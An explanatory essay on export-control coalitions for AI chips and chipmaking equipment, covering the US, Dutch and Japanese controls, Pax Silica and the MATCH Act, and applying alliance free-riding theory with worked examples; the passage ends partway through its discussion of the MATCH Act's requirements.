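# Free riding and defection in multinational coalitions that control AI chips

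## AI chips, the countries that control them, and three ways a coalition can fail

Since 2022 a handful of governments have restricted who may buy the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. They mainly target China, and their main concern is artificial intelligence. Training and running large AI models takes enormous processing power, known as compute, which in practice comes from a few kinds of advanced chip. The United States leads the restrictions but cannot run them alone, because firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply parts of the production chain that US firms do not.

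A denial coalition is a group of countries that agree to withhold chips or chip-making equipment from a rival. Its members share an aim but bear unequal costs, so a member may do less than its share, let restricted goods reach the rival, or leave. Scholars have studied the same problems in military alliances, Cold War export controls and economic sanctions.

### From design to finished chip

US firms dominate the design of AI chips, which is the first step in making them. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, lay out a circuit of tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the finished design to a manufacturer as a computer file.

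Fabrication, or manufacturing, happens mostly in Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors. The factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a film of material, another prints a pattern on it with light, and a third etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection tools then check for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, and a wafer takes months to finish. The industry groups chips into generations, or nodes, and labels them in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.

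Lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer, is the hardest to copy. A machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. ASML and Japanese companies sell the next most advanced type, argon fluoride immersion machines. In 2019 the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography machines, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. China's best lithography company was then more than fifteen years behind.

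US firms lead in much of the remaining equipment, including deposition, etching and process control tools. Japan is strong in machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, electron-beam tools that make the masks, and very pure chemicals.

The last component is memory. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers place stacks of fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the US company Micron makes most of the rest.

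A chokepoint is an input that only one or a few countries can supply. The United States holds several, but CSIS judged the Dutch and Japanese ones in lithography to be even stronger. Sojun Park, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that Washington cannot slow China's progress much without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. The countries whose cooperation matters most are therefore also the ones whose companies have the most sales to give up.

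### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Dutch government had stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019, but the wider campaign began on October 7, 2022, when the Biden administration published rules restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules applied to the production of processors at the 16-nanometre node or better, with similar thresholds for two kinds of memory. Eleven types of machine were used only for chips this advanced, and US officials would review applications to sell them to Chinese-owned companies with a "presumption of denial", in effect a ban. Factories in China could still buy older, general-purpose machines unless they made chips that met the thresholds.

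Washington had consulted its allies, but it acted alone. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because it wanted to show that it would bear any cost it asked its allies to bear. Soon after the rules came out, the US Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep supplying their own factories in China.

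Acting alone was risky for the United States because of backfill, in which one country's firms make the sales that another country's firms may no longer make. Before October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to compete with US firms in the tools where US firms led, because catching up would have cost billions of dollars for a small and unprofitable share of the market. The US rules could have changed that. A Japanese company that developed a substitute tool would have had the Chinese market to itself, and could later have used the revenue to compete with US firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the US equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With such help available to China, the United States would have lost the sales and strengthened its competitors while barely slowing China.

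In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join. Officials preferred to call this an understanding rather than a deal, and the three governments published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People familiar with the talks told CSIS that the understanding covered advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to backfill. Each government then had to write it into its own law. Japan's new rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules that September. Taiwan had already said that it would support the US foreign direct product rule, an extraterritorial control under which Washington claims authority over goods made with US technology, even when foreign firms make and sell them abroad.

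The resulting coalition consists of national rules that roughly match. It has no treaty or common list of goods, and each government can rewrite its own rules.

The United States has since rewritten its rules several times. In December 2024 it tightened them again and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the Biden administration, in its last days, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for trusted allies and stricter ones for countries through which chips might reach China. The rule never took effect. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. The administration said the rule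 would have stifled American innovation and damaged US diplomatic relations. Guidance issued in May 2026 clarified when companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered businesses outside China.

Meanwhile the Trump administration had started its own group, Pax Silica. Seven countries signed its declaration on December 12, 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. At a summit in June the State Department announced the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece as members, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Several Latin American countries followed within days. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Information Technology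 and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. In early December 2026 the group had about 26 countries plus the European Union, though counts vary by source and method. Taiwan attended the founding meeting as a guest and has not signed, though Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes it in the group.

Pax Silica is mainly a supply coalition rather than a denial coalition, and seeks minerals, energy, factories and investment that depend less on China. Coordinated export controls are one aim among several, according to Alsaidi (2026) in *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, a Syrian state news agency report that draws on Reuters. The group took a step towards technology protection on November 15, 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on shared definitions of sensitive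 technology and set up five working groups, but took on no treaty obligations and imposed no new trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). They also did not adopt a common control list, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The Netherlands, home of the strongest chokepoint in the chain, was not among the ten, although officials expected it to sign soon afterwards with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. European governments had complained beforehand of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

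The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, with Taiwan's support, withhold equipment from China. A much larger group of countries has signed statements of principle. Kazakhstan or Panama can join the larger group and give up almost nothing, because neither has an advanced chip industry whose sales it would have to restrict. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, and the harder question is what the few governments with something to lose will do.

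### Under-contribution, leakage and defection

Commentators often say that a coalition is "cracking" without saying which of several quite different things has gone wrong.

Under-contribution occurs when a government stays in the coalition but does little. Suppose a country bans sales of the newest lithography machines to China but lets its engineers keep repairing the older ones there, and assigns only three officials to check all its export licences. It has broken no promise and can point to the ban it passed. The government may be free riding, contributing less because the efforts of others already provide the benefit. It may also do little because it thinks the danger is small or because it lacks trained staff.

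Coalition members may never have agreed on how much each should restrict, so they can disagree about whether one of them is doing too little. The Dutch government maintains that it already restricts what needs restricting, but supporters of the pending MATCH Act disagree. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the US bill as forcing allies to tighten their controls.

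Leakage occurs when restricted goods reach the target despite the rules, usually because of a firm. For example, a trading company in Malaysia might order servers full of Nvidia chips for a local data centre, then relabel the crates and ship them to a buyer in Shenzhen. This can happen without any government deciding to allow it, since the exporting country may have enforced its rules in good faith and Malaysia may not belong to any coalition. A firm can also exploit a gap in the rules without lying, for instance by buying chips for a subsidiary in a country the rules do not cover. Better enforcement can catch smugglers, but closing the gap requires a new rule.

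Defection is a member government's open decision to break, relax or leave the common controls. If the Dutch government announced tomorrow that ASML could again sell its best immersion machines to any Chinese factory, that would be defection, and every other member would know the same day. The coalition's leader, the United States, can defect too. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, then reversed the decision that summer. This was arguably not defection in the strict sense, since the January 2023 understanding covered equipment and the chip rules were America's own, but the effect on allies is similar. Park writes that reports of disagreement inside the Trump administration over such sales have made allies less sure that the United States is committed to the controls it asks them to adopt.

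The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. A government that knowingly leaves a smuggling route open is under-contributing, even though a firm moves the goods. How backfill is classified depends on what countries have agreed to at the time. A Japanese company that sold tools to China to replace US ones in November 2022 would have broken no rule or promise, but if the Japanese government had permitted the same sale a year later, the government would have broken its commitment.

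Distinguishing the three kinds of failure still matters, because evidence of one is poor evidence of another. The smuggling of a thousand chips is evidence about customs checks and criminal profits, but it shows little about whether the Japanese or Dutch government is loyal to the coalition. A coalition can also keep all its members for years while its controls achieve almost nothing.

### Denying a rival and restraining oneself

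The timeline above covers only denial. Governments could also use their control of chips for a restraint coalition, in which countries, possibly including rivals, agree to limit their own use of compute. For instance, they might agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of processing power. The chip supply chain would matter here too, because a government that knows where the advanced chips are has some idea of who could break the limit.

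Denial coalitions and restraint coalitions offer different rewards for cheating. When a government cheats in a denial coalition, its companies earn money in China, and it may also win goodwill in Beijing or escape retaliation. The rival gets the dangerous capability, but the cheating government bears only part of the resulting harm because other countries share it. In a restraint coalition, the cheating government gets the capability itself. If advanced AI brings large military or economic advantages, a member that secretly trains a stronger model while the others hold back may end up ahead of all of them, a much larger gain than any export contract would bring.

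Fear also affects export controls and AI restraint agreements differently. A Dutch minister who suspects that Japan is quietly licensing sales of chipmaking machines worries about lost business, and has time to find out and complain. An official who runs a country's AI programme under a restraint agreement, and suspects that a rival is training in secret, worries about falling behind for good. That official may break the agreement without wanting any advantage, just to avoid being the only one who kept it. Discovering a violation early also matters more under a restraint agreement, because nobody can undo a finished training run. A government can stop machine sales after discovering them, and machines already delivered still need parts and service from the country that made them.

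Under limits that bind everyone, including the rival, each member gets the others' restraint in return for its own. A denial coalition lacks this advantage, because its target gives nothing back and has strong reason to offer members money or threaten them until one gives way. China has used trade restrictions as punishment before, and CSIS thought this was why all three governments said so little about their 2023 understanding.

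In the existing coalition, particular members bear the costs of controls whose benefits are spread across many countries. Japanese equipment makers rely heavily on Chinese customers, and when Tokyo restricted their exports in 2023, some policymakers and business leaders objected that Japan would lose business and provoke Beijing. Any security the controls produce goes to the United States and to every other country that worries about Chinese military power, including those that gave up nothing. Four views of such coalitions differ on what makes a member accept the costs of controls that mostly protect others.

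## The view that allies will free ride because denial is a public good

On this view, nothing reliably stops allies from free riding, because denial is a public good. The coalition cannot keep any member from benefiting, and one member's benefit leaves no less for the rest. A government that considers only its own interest will want denial but prefer that others pay for it.

The theory behind this view began as an explanation of defence spending in NATO. In the 1960s the smaller members spent smaller shares of their national income on defence than the United States did, although most of them were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) concluded that national interest alone could produce this pattern, which some observers blamed on irresponsibility. The reasoning also applies to countries without a treaty.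 *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1967) notes that whenever two countries share an enemy and one of them weakens it, the other may benefit too, even if the two are barely on speaking terms.

### How much each country buys

A country with no allies keeps buying defence until the value it gets from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. If it stopped earlier, it would pass up defence worth more than its price.

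If the country gains an ally, it benefits from the ally's purchases as well as its own, so the next unit is worth less to it and it buys less. Olson and Zeckhauser call this relationship a reaction function, which gives the amount the country would buy for every amount its allies might buy. The alliance settles where each member's purchase is its best response to the others' purchases.

They illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it if each country were alone. Once the two are allied and Big Atlantis has bought the amount it wants, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. "Big" refers to the value a country places on defence, which may be high because the country is rich or because it is frightened. If two allies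 have equal incomes, the more worried one pays a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits.

This all-or-nothing result depends on Olson and Zeckhauser's initial assumption that a country does not become less willing to spend more on defence when it has already spent heavily. When they drop this assumption, the small country usually buys some defence, but still less than its proportional share. Suppose Big Atlantis is exactly twice the size of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per person, and buys exactly twice as much defence. Both benefit from the combined total. Big Atlantis would then be willing to pay twice as much as Little Atlantis for one more unit, but the unit costs both of them the same. They cannot both be satisfied with what they are buying, so either Big Atlantis will buy more or Little Atlantis will buy less.

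The total is also less than would be best for the members together. One more unit benefits all of them, so the alliance should keep buying until the members' combined benefit from the next unit equals its cost. Each member stops when its own benefit equals the cost, which happens sooner.

### An example in lost exports

Suppose two countries, Big and Little, can withhold exports from a rival, and each unit of denial costs the country that supplies it $1 billion in lost exports. Big values total denial G at 10 ln G and Little values it at 4 ln G, both in billions of dollars. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as G grows, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The next unit is worth 10/G to Big and 4/G to Little.

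Big supplies units until 10/G equals 1, at 10 units. Another unit would then be worth only 0.4 to Little and would cost it 1, so Little supplies nothing. The next unit is worth 14/G to the two together, so their best total is 14 units.

Suppose Little supplied the missing 4 units while Big stayed at 10. Little would gain 1.35 in security but lose 4 in exports, a net loss of 2.65. Big would gain 3.36 and lose nothing. Together they would be better off by 0.71, but Little has no reason to supply the units because it would be worse off. A penalty or reward worth more than 2.65 would change Little's choice, and Big could use up to 3.36 of its gain to provide it without ending up worse off.

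This result depends on Big staying at 10. If Little volunteered 4 units, Big's best response would be to cut its own supply to 6. Little's units would only replace Big's, and the total would still be 10. A small country that wants to help therefore has reason to first ask the large one to promise not to reduce its own supply.

Olson and Zeckhauser recommended that allies split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit. In the example, Big would pay 10/14 of the cost of the last 4 units and Little 4/14. Big would pay 2.86 and gain 3.36, and Little would pay 1.14 and gain 1.35, so both would agree. NATO members were already splitting the cost of shared depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser expected lectures about fairness to be divisive and useless because small contributions were "securely grounded" in national interests.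 Park applies similar logic when he urges Washington to offset the uneven costs that its chip controls impose on allied economies.

A payment is harder to arrange when the target can make an offer too. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a sanctioning country and its target bidding for the support of a large third country. Neither bidder can credibly promise so much that it would end up worse off than if all three countries acted alone. When they fitted the model to the sanctions on Russian oil, the version in which India and China cooperate with Russia matched the trade data best. They estimate that the sanctions could have been roughly 70 percent more effective if the sanctioning countries had made India and China a better offer, or if India and China had acted alone.

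In the example of Big and Little, Little needs at least 2.65 to join and Big will pay at most 3.36, so a rival could outbid Big by offering Little more than 0.71 to keep selling. Morgan and Xia also find that a sanctioner may prefer to lose the bidding, because the target's payment is a cost to the target. That helps less with chip controls, which are meant to deny China a capability rather than make it poorer.

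### When members contribute more than the model predicts

Olson and Zeckhauser describe one case in which large allies need not bear a disproportionate share of the burden. In an all-out war or a period of extreme insecurity, defence can become a "superior good", their term for something on which a country spends all of any increase in its income. Help from an ally works like extra income, so a country in this position does not relax when the ally does more. Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American support grew. Nothing similar has happened with chips. The governments concerned are at peace with China and trade with it heavily, so a Japanese or Dutch minister can reasonably treat American restraint as a reason to give up a little less.

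Even in that case the total would fall short of the best one, as long as members still valued additional units.

Allies also have less reason to free ride when contributing brings them private benefits, which go only to the country that contributes. Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, which may also have strengthened NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that a quarrelsome alliance may work fairly well, because members who distrust one another keep larger forces.

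Export controls might carry private benefits for the countries that make the equipment. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a Chinese state-owned toolmaker, SiCarrier, that shares an owner with several factories full of American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The committee expects those factories to use the machines to speed SiCarrier's progress. If the committee is right, withholding machines also protects the Dutch company ASML from a future competitor, which gives the Dutch government some reason to do so even if no other country cared. Critics of the controls think the private effect is negative. According to ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), cutting off sales forces China to become more self-sufficient. This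 dispute is unresolved, and the answer affects how much free riding to expect.

### Why the large ally bargains badly

Olson and Zeckhauser thought the largest member of an alliance usually could not credibly threaten to refuse to contribute until the others do. If the United States had cut its defence spending to nothing to make Europeans pay more, the Soviet Union might have taken advantage in ways that no later agreement could reverse. Expelling a small member would not help either, because an alliance loses when a member falls to the enemy, whereas a large firm gains when it drives a small competitor out of business. The large country also has more to lose if the alliance weakens, and less to gain from a successful threat, because a small ally can add only so much.

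The same thing happens with Big and Little. Suppose Big announces that it will supply nothing unless Little supplies 4 units, and Little refuses. Big must then choose between no denial and the 10 units it was already willing to pay for, and it will choose the 10. Whatever Little does, Big's best response is to bring the total up to 10, and Little knows this. Little isn't bluffing when it refuses, because supplying nothing is its best choice.

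Big cannot commit to staying out. If it could, Little would supply 4 units by itself, and Big would end up slightly better off than when it pays for all 10 (10 ln 4 is 13.9, while 10 ln 10 minus the cost of 10 is 13.0). Washington did nearly the opposite by imposing its controls first, in October 2022. That may have been good diplomacy, but in this model it removes its allies' reason to pay.

Yet the Netherlands and Japan joined within four months. Pressure from Washington may have been one reason. The argument above does not apply to a threat to penalise an ally's firms, because the leader can carry it out without giving up its own controls. Another possible reason is that countries' controls on chipmaking equipment do not combine in the way the model assumes.

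### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Olson and Zeckhauser treat an alliance's strength as the sum of what its members provide, so a large ally can always make up for a small one. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* compares this sum rule with two others, which describe other kinds of public goods. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines how much water the dyke can hold back. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the amount and the rest add nothing, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one finds it.

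How countries' export controls combine depends on what the rival can buy elsewhere. If either of two countries can supply a tool, the rival buys from whichever will sell, so the laxer country determines the result (the weakest-link rule). If the rival needs a different tool from each country and cannot replace either one, a single refusal is enough (the best-shot rule). The countries' controls roughly add up when suppliers compete but none can expand enough to replace what another withholds.

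Big and Little behave differently under each rule, even with the same values and costs. Under the weakest-link rule, each unit of denial requires both of them to give up a unit of exports. Little is willing to give up 4 units, and Big would achieve nothing by withholding more than that, so Big also stops at 4. Little can't free ride, because there would be no denial if it did nothing. Denial is still below the best joint level of 7, but moving from 4 to 7 would lose Little only 0.76 and gain Big 2.60. Big could therefore secure Little's cooperation with a much smaller payment than under the sum rule.

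But any matched level below 4 is also stable. If Little expects Big to stop at 2, Little has no reason to go past 2. Each side's confidence in the other matters more under this rule, and doubts about American policy could do damage that they would not do if efforts added up.

Under the best-shot rule only one country needs to act, and the smaller country can end up paying for everyone. If Big supplies 10, Little supplies nothing. But if Little has already supplied 4, Big supplies nothing, because raising the level to 10 would cost Big 10 and bring it a benefit of only 9.16.

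| How efforts combine | What Big and Little supply when each decides alone | Best joint total | Payment that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Big 10, Little 0 | 14 | Big pays Little between 2.65 and 3.36 |
| Weakest link | 4 each | 7 | Big pays Little between 0.76 and 2.60 |
| Best shot | Big 10 and Little 0, or Little 4 and Big 0 | 14, from one country | Starting from Big's 10, Little pays Big between 0.64 and 1.35 |

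Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the three rules in laboratory experiments in which players contributed in turn. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, which strongly confirmed the theory. Laboratory players are very different from trade ministries, but the experiments show that the rule itself changes behaviour.

The alliance model predicts that small members contribute too little and that the group gets less of the good as a result. Both parts hold together only when members' efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, a member that does nothing gets none of the good. Under the best-shot rule, idle members free ride, but their effort would have added nothing, and the only shortfall arises because the country that acts ignores the benefit to the others.

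### Lithography, deposition tools and finished chips

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, on which ASML has a monopoly, is the clearest best-shot case, because a factory cannot replace the machines with more American etching tools or Japanese coating tools. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Washington persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the licence for a machine meant for SMIC, China's leading maker of processors. That one refusal was enough to block the machine. Every other country that worries about Chinese chips benefited while the Netherlands lost the sale, so in this case the United States was free riding on a smaller ally. Germany could probably have blocked the machine too, because the German company Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's optics and ASML has told investors that it could not operate without them.

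Despite the refusal, Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, although less efficiently, on older immersion machines, which Japan also sells. If the Netherlands refused to sell these machines and Japan did not, Chinese factories could buy Japanese ones, as far as quality and supply allowed. The weakest-link rule therefore applies between those two governments. No American company makes lithography machines, so American restraint contributes nothing at this step unless Washington can control what the other two countries sell.

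Deposition and etching tools are a weakest-link case that includes the United States. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron to sell these tools. If the United States alone forbids a sale, Tokyo Electron can often make the sale instead. A commentary in The Diplomat (2024) compared unilateral controls of this kind to "damming half the river".

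The chance to backfill also makes restraint more expensive than in the simple example, where a country that does nothing only keeps its own exports. Suppose that also giving up Big's former customers doubles Little's cost of restraint to 2 per unit. Little then stops at 2 units instead of 4, and Big's restraint beyond that point only enriches Little's firms.

The actual controls roughly fit the public-good model. The House Select Committee reports that Japan and the Netherlands issued country-wide bans, similar to the American ones, on the most advanced tools. The United States also restricted a long list of named Chinese companies across a much wider range of equipment and servicing, and no ally has taken comparable measures. In the model, the smaller countries stopped there because they valued further denial at less than it would cost them, but the model does not explain why they valued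 it so little.

In an example from ITIF, American companies could not sell China certain chip-testing equipment, but Japanese companies could, and Chinese companies already had some capability of their own. When the target can supply itself, it is the weakest link, and even agreement among all the exporters would achieve little.

Finished chips come closest to the sum rule, because they can be counted and China's stock of foreign compute is the total of what gets through. At the point of first sale, either the United States or Taiwan can block Nvidia's processors, which need both an American designer and a Taiwanese factory. After that the chips spread to data centres and resellers around the world, and keeping them out of China depends on many customs offices and licensing departments. If an extra inspector in a transit country catches fifty servers, fifty fewer reach China. The transit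 country pays the inspector's salary and annoys its own traders, while the benefit goes mostly to countries that worry more about China. It is in Little's position under the sum rule, so we should expect it to do almost nothing. If smugglers can switch routes easily, however, the number of chips that reach China depends on the laxest port, and careful inspection anywhere else is largely wasted.

### The argument in Washington

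American supporters of tighter rules usually argue that foreign firms are the free riders. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt the American controls on chipmaking equipment. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, endorsed the bill in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, 2026). He argued that the United States had borne the economic and political costs of the controls while leaving foreign suppliers room to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

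Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, said that the status quo "puts American companies last". His Democratic co-sponsor, Andy Kim, objected that China can buy tools and servicing from allied firms that American firms may not sell (Office of Sen. Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) said this puts American toolmakers at a competitive disadvantage against Dutch and Japanese ones. At a House hearing in November 2025, the analyst Dean Ball called the result the "worst of both worlds", since American firms lose revenue and China keeps advancing anyway (Medill on the Hill, *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking*, 2025).

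The House Select Committee on the CCP offers the most detailed evidence. It found that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron increased their sales to the Chinese companies that Washington had restricted, while the three large American toolmakers sold less to them. The committee wants toolmakers in all the allied countries to bear the short-term pain equally. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* describes a letter in which lawmakers also complained that allied rules cover certain ASML and Tokyo Electron machines only when they are shipped to particular Chinese companies.

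These complaints combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that allies enjoy security at American expense, which is free riding in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense and could be true even if allied firms sold nothing extra. The second is that allied firms take business from American ones, which requires that they make competing products. This claim fits Tokyo Electron well but ASML much less well, since the committee itself says that American toolmakers effectively do not challenge ASML in lithography, its main business. Dutch lithography sales may weaken the controls without replacing American sales.

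American firms have also done better in China than the complaints suggest. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese factories were stockpiling before the next round of controls. These figures and the committee's can both be right, because American firms lost sales to restricted companies but made up for them with sales to other Chinese buyers. On this evidence, the overall commercial sacrifice has so far been modest.

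The free-riding argument is also harder to sustain if restraint costs toolmakers little, as supporters of tighter controls often say. In October 2024 the leaders of the House committee wrote to Japan's ambassador asking for tighter restrictions, and dismissed claims that the existing ones had materially hurt companies such as Tokyo Electron (The Japan Times, 2024). The committee's 2025 report cites executives of ASML and KLA, an American toolmaker, who said that if China could not build chip factories, customers would build them elsewhere and still need the machines. CSIS reached much the same conclusion about total demand. If they are right, allies would save little by avoiding restraint. In the earlier example, if each unit cost half as much, Little would provide 8 units instead of 4 under the weakest-link rule. Allies that still hold back from tighter controls must then either expect higher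 costs than American lawmakers do, including from Chinese retaliation, or see less value in denial.

Olson and Zeckhauser noted that small countries may value collective defense less because they are small. A small country's sacrifices barely affect the global balance, so it has little reason to dwell on the danger. They suggested that this might partly explain why small states were drawn to neutralism while the superpowers kept stressing the urgency of their struggle. If so, outsiders would find it hard to tell a Dutch official's sincere doubts about the threat from a Dutch interest in letting others pay.

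The Dutch government does not accept that it is shirking. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen insisted in Beijing on November 25 that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute.

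The MATCH Act, still a proposal in early December 2026, would give allies 150 days to align their controls. After that, the US Commerce Department would extend American jurisdiction to foreign tools that contain American technology. This goes further than the penalty in the example, which changes Little's incentives but leaves it the choice. Washington would in effect supply the Dutch and Japanese share of denial itself, and Dutch and Japanese firms would bear the cost.

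## The view that the leading country must compel its allies

If allies are reluctant to restrict chip exports because they would lose more than they gain, the leading country can pay them or pressure them. Supporters of compulsion expect payment and persuasion to achieve too little and take too long. They also think the United States can regulate its allies' firms directly, which few coalition leaders could do. Its means were cruder in the 1950s, when it could threaten to withhold aid from allies that traded with the Soviet bloc.

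### The case for compulsion

Persuading allies has been slow and only partly successful. Japan took nine months to follow the American equipment rules and the Netherlands took eleven, and both adopted narrower rules. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes Washington repeatedly tightening its rules first and giving Japan and the Netherlands time to catch up. According to the article, Congress is no longer willing to wait.

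Compulsion is possible because nearly every advanced chipmaking tool depends on American technology. ASML's EUV machines use a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. Tokyo Electron's etching machines contain chips, and almost all chips are designed with American software or made with American equipment. If American law covers any machine with such components, Washington can forbid its sale without needing Dutch or Japanese consent.

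Such a rule also removes the gain from backfill. In the example of Big and Little, the chance to take over Big's former customers cut the amount Little would withhold from 4 units to 2. If Big's law stops Little's firms from serving those customers, Little withholds 4 again. Big's firms also lose their best argument against the controls, which is that foreign competitors will take the business.

### How a Dutch machine comes under American law

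Goods made in the United States remain subject to American export rules wherever they go, so a Dutch company may need American permission to resell an American pump to a Chinese factory. Two other rules can apply to goods that foreign firms make abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, most foreign products going to China come under American export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value. Controlled parts are those that would need a licence if shipped to China separately. Suppose a Japanese company sells a $4 million etching machine containing $600,000 of controlled American parts. The share is 15 percent, so the machine falls outside American export law. If the threshold were zero, a single controlled valve would bring the whole machine under American export law.

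Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can come under American law if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may contain no American parts and still be covered, because TSMC uses American deposition and etching machines. In 2020 the United States applied the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Taiwan's government had not banned the sales.

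In December 2024 the Biden administration wrote a version of the rule for chipmaking equipment, with a zero threshold for American content. It exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. Japan and the Netherlands already controlled similar tools themselves, and the exemption spared Washington a dispute with the two governments whose help it most needed. It also left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell whatever their own governments allowed.

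### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would in effect withdraw this exemption from any ally that did not adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. Each chamber of Congress has its own version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets this timetable:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What American officials must do |
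|---|---|
| Immediately | Open talks with allied countries that make the equipment |
| 60 days | List the machines and factories to which the controls apply |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might bring allies in |
| 150 days | Extend America's own controls to everything on the list, then certify that all the allies match or name those that do not |
| Up to 240 days | Finish the certification, if officials have used a single waiver of up to 90 days |

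Officials could use the waiver only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps to match.

Allies would have to adopt two kinds of control. The first would bar every factory in China, except existing foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's, from buying certain machines, and it goes well beyond the most advanced ones. It covers any tool that no Chinese company makes in volume to the standard of the world leader. It also covers all immersion lithography machines, however imprecise, and several specialised etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, whether or not officials decide that they meet that test.

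The other control would bar particular factories from buying any equipment or parts within reach of American law. These include China's advanced chip factories and any facility with ties to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong, or any Chinese toolmaker. Cutting off the toolmakers would protect ASML and Tokyo Electron from future rivals, a private benefit that might soften their governments' objections.

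Both controls also cover servicing, which the bill defines broadly enough to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Machines already in Chinese factories would therefore lose the manufacturer's support.

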